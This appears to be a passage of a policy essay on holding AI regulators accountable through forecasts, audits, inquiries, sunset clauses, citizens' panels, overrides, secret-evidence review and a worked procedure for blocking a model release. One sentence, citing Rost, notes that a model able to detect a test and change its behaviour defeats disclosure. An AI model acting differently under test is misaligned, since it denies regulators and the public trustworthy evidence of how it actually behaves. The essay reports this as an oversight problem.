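British inflation passed 11% in October 2022, and the Bank of England's forecasts had missed most of the rise. The Bank's board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to find out what was wrong. The Bank had published its forecasts, so he could judge its record. He reported in 2024 that the forecasts had become much less accurate, as had those of other central banks, and that some of the Bank's software was seriously out of date. The Bank accepted his recommendations and has since published alternative scenarios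 alongside its main forecast.

AI testers could publish forecasts too. If they gave each of 20 safeguards a 90% chance of surviving a year of attacks, about two should fail. If the forecasts were right and the failures independent, the chance of six or more failures would be about 1%, so a legislature that saw six would have good reason to send in an auditor.

However, the Bank chose its own reviewer. A legislature should appoint the auditor of an AI regulator. The auditor would also need better methods than the regulator's. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint rely on methods that do not yet exist.

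Published dissents show outsiders where officials disagree, but making all their discussions public can discourage officials from voicing disagreement. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that Federal Reserve policymakers voiced less disagreement after learning in 1993 that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings. An AI regulator could publish votes and short signed reasons but keep its discussions private.

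Near misses need an investigator who can criticise the regulator as well as the companies. American aviation has had one for decades, the National Transportation Safety Board, though it cannot order anyone to follow its advice. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in about three years. The aviation regulator had the data but had not acted on the pattern, and the inquiry exposed this only after the disaster. An AI statute should therefore require an inquiry after a set number of near misses, and require the regulator to reply. Even then, an inquiry can examine only dangers that have already appeared in some form.

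### Expiry dates and citizens' panels

When voters have not made up their minds, a legislature can grant a power for a few years and then vote again. In 1978 Congress provided for special prosecutors, later called independent counsels, to investigate senior officials with some protection from dismissal. The law expired unless Congress renewed it every few years. By 1999, after counsels had investigated administrations of both parties, few politicians still wanted the system, and Congress let the law expire.

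Expiry can also end a power with broad support. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew federal security rules for high-risk chemical plants, but a single senator blocked a quick vote and the programme lapsed. An AI law with an expiry date should therefore guarantee a vote before that date. Legislators would still not learn from that vote what the public would accept.

A citizens' panel might indicate what the wider public would decide. In 2016 Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge, which considered the constitutional ban on abortion. After months of hearings, 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The two results were close, though the panel's advice may have influenced voters.

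*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. After three months of briefings, the council would select three "constitutions", documents that specify a model's values. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. Frazier points out that Facebook once let all its users vote on some policies and too few took part. A similar panel could consider the specific trade-offs that polls leave out.

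A small panel can reach a different view from the country as a whole. If 55% of citizens would support a proposal after the same briefing, a random panel of 100 would still fail to produce a majority for it about 18% of the time. In Frazier's plan, CAISI would also help choose the briefing material, which gives officials some influence over the panel's answers. Because nobody can vote the members out, a panel should advise the legislature and leave the decision to it.

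### Overrides and compensation

An elected politician can openly take over a decision that creates large gains and losses. In 2015 Germany's cartel office stopped the supermarket chain Edeka from buying a smaller rival. The economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, approved the purchase in 2016 to protect jobs. The independent monopolies commission had advised against it, and its chairman resigned in protest. A court then suspended the approval, partly because Gabriel had held private talks that were missing from the record, and the companies eventually settled.

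Voters at least knew who had put jobs before competition. But the override did not give competitors and shoppers the same access to the minister as the companies concerned. A minister who overrules an AI regulator should therefore have to publish a list of meetings with the companies affected by the decision.

Overruling a regulator does not compensate the people its rules have harmed. American legislators have tried to compensate workers who lose their jobs to imports by offering income support and retraining. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases went to lenient and strict investigators, and found that those who received help earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Even so, Congress let the programme stop accepting new workers in 2022. A fund for customers or small developers harmed by AI rules could also lapse unless the statute finances it in advance, and it could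 not help people who never learn that the rules harmed them.

### Secret evidence

Nearly all of these devices need information, and information about frontier AI is often missing or secret. The Next Web reports that the threshold for coverage by the government's unpublished testing framework is classified, although the framework itself is not. Sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) say the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities but does not clearly define the phrase.

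Public test results have also become scarcer. After reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote a letter asking the administration to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one of them after four days. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the government's testing centre were informally answering to a White House office. Testers who answer to the White House may find it hard to publish a result that embarrasses the president.

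An expiry date does little good if legislators and voters don't know what they are renewing. Congress renewed a section of the Patriot Act in 2010 and 2011, when the public did not know that the NSA was using it to collect phone records in bulk. An illegal leak revealed the practice in 2013. When the section next expired, in 2015, Congress used the deadline to end the bulk collection.

Some secrecy is reasonable. NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, says that developers often give testers models with reduced or no safeguards. A detailed report on such a model could help an attacker. But the Cato Institute argues that officials can withhold dangerous details and still publish the definition of a covered model. They could also publish the name of the official who decides and the grounds for blocking a model. Judges, auditors and a few legislators with security clearance could examine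 the withheld details.

Confidential company data needs a similar go-between. Under Anthropic's framework, an independent evaluator would see the full version of a developer's risk report and then publish a review that covers whether the developer was right to remove material from the public version. This would work better if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

Medical regulators already provide something like this accountability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Bovens's three parts to rate six arrangements for overseeing AI, and rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices as strong. The FDA reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of reported problems and can recall a device. These are one author's ratings, and most of the devices do a single narrow job. Rost argues that disclosure stops helping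 when a model can detect a test and change its behaviour. The regulator then has no confidential evidence of how the model behaves outside tests, and an auditor with full access would know little more than the public.

### Whether the control is real

Hearings, audits and panels could also make unaccountable power look respectable without limiting it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Abiri argues that the board's reasoned rulings can make those decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech, because better procedure cannot substitute for "public authorship."

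This criticism fits a panel that officials may ignore without explanation, or an auditor whom the regulator can dismiss. It fits less well where a device has changed a decision, as when the German court suspended Gabriel's approval. A device that has never reversed a decision is harder to judge, because officials may have behaved well for fear of it. Bovens therefore requires only that consequences be possible.

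Even effective controls cannot replace a choice that the legislature has avoided making. Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review that judges cannot cure a democratic deficit in independent regulators. A court can decide whether a model exceeds a risk threshold, but not whether voters accept the threshold. Controls that add veto positions also leave a government less able to act, as Scharpf notes. If five bodies could each cancel an order to block a model, the developer would have to persuade only one of them.

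### A power to block releases

Suppose Congress creates a five-member board in the Commerce Department whose members the president can dismiss. The statute lets the board block a model for helping novices make a pathogen if the model raises their success rate on a secret laboratory task by more than 20 percentage points.

A separate testing office gives the task to 80 novices. Of the 40 who use the model, 18 succeed, compared with 6 of the 40 who have only the internet. The difference is 30 percentage points, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be from about 11 to 49. Three members vote to block the model. The other two dissent because they are not confident that it exceeds the threshold.

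| Deadline | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The chair signs the order and sends the full evidence to a federal court, cleared legislators and the developer's cleared lawyers | The model, the danger, each member's vote and the expiry date |
| Day 7 | The board explains its decision, and the testing office states whether it agrees | Both success rates and the dissent, but not the laboratory task |
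| Day 14 | The order lapses unless the court has upheld it | The ruling, with a summary of any secret passages |
| Day 21 | Last day for the commerce secretary to overrule a block that the court has upheld | Signed reasons and a list of meetings with interested companies |
| Day 60 | The secretary's decision lapses unless Congress has approved it | Each legislator's vote |

The court would check whether the testers did their work properly and whether the result met the statutory test. Congress should specify whether the best estimate is enough, since the two dissenters would otherwise have a good argument. The government would have to prove its case quickly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) classifies limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, meaning that officials stop speech before it happens. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors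 to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof.

The secretary could not dispute the test result, but could weigh things the board may not consider, such as medical benefits or relations with an ally. If Congress did nothing, the secretary's decision would lapse and the block would return, so Congress could reverse the secretary without having to overcome a veto.

These deadlines suit a model that its developer can switch off, but not one whose weights have been published. The secretary's permission to publish weights should therefore take effect only once Congress has approved it, and the court should be able to extend the first 14 days if it needs more time. A developer that adds safeguards should get a new test within a fixed period, say ten days, so that a justified block does not last longer than the danger.

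The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply no matter which legal power the government uses. Otherwise, officials could avoid the whole procedure by using export controls again.

All these steps restrain a board that blocks too much. If one member had changed sides, the board would have approved the model by three votes to two, and there would have been no order to review. The statute should therefore cover approvals too. When the testing office finds a model above the threshold and the board still wants to allow it, the developer should have to wait seven days after the board publishes its reasons and each member's vote. A week is too short for Congress to pass a law, but it would give the secretary time to step in, and the public would know before the release who had accepted the risk.
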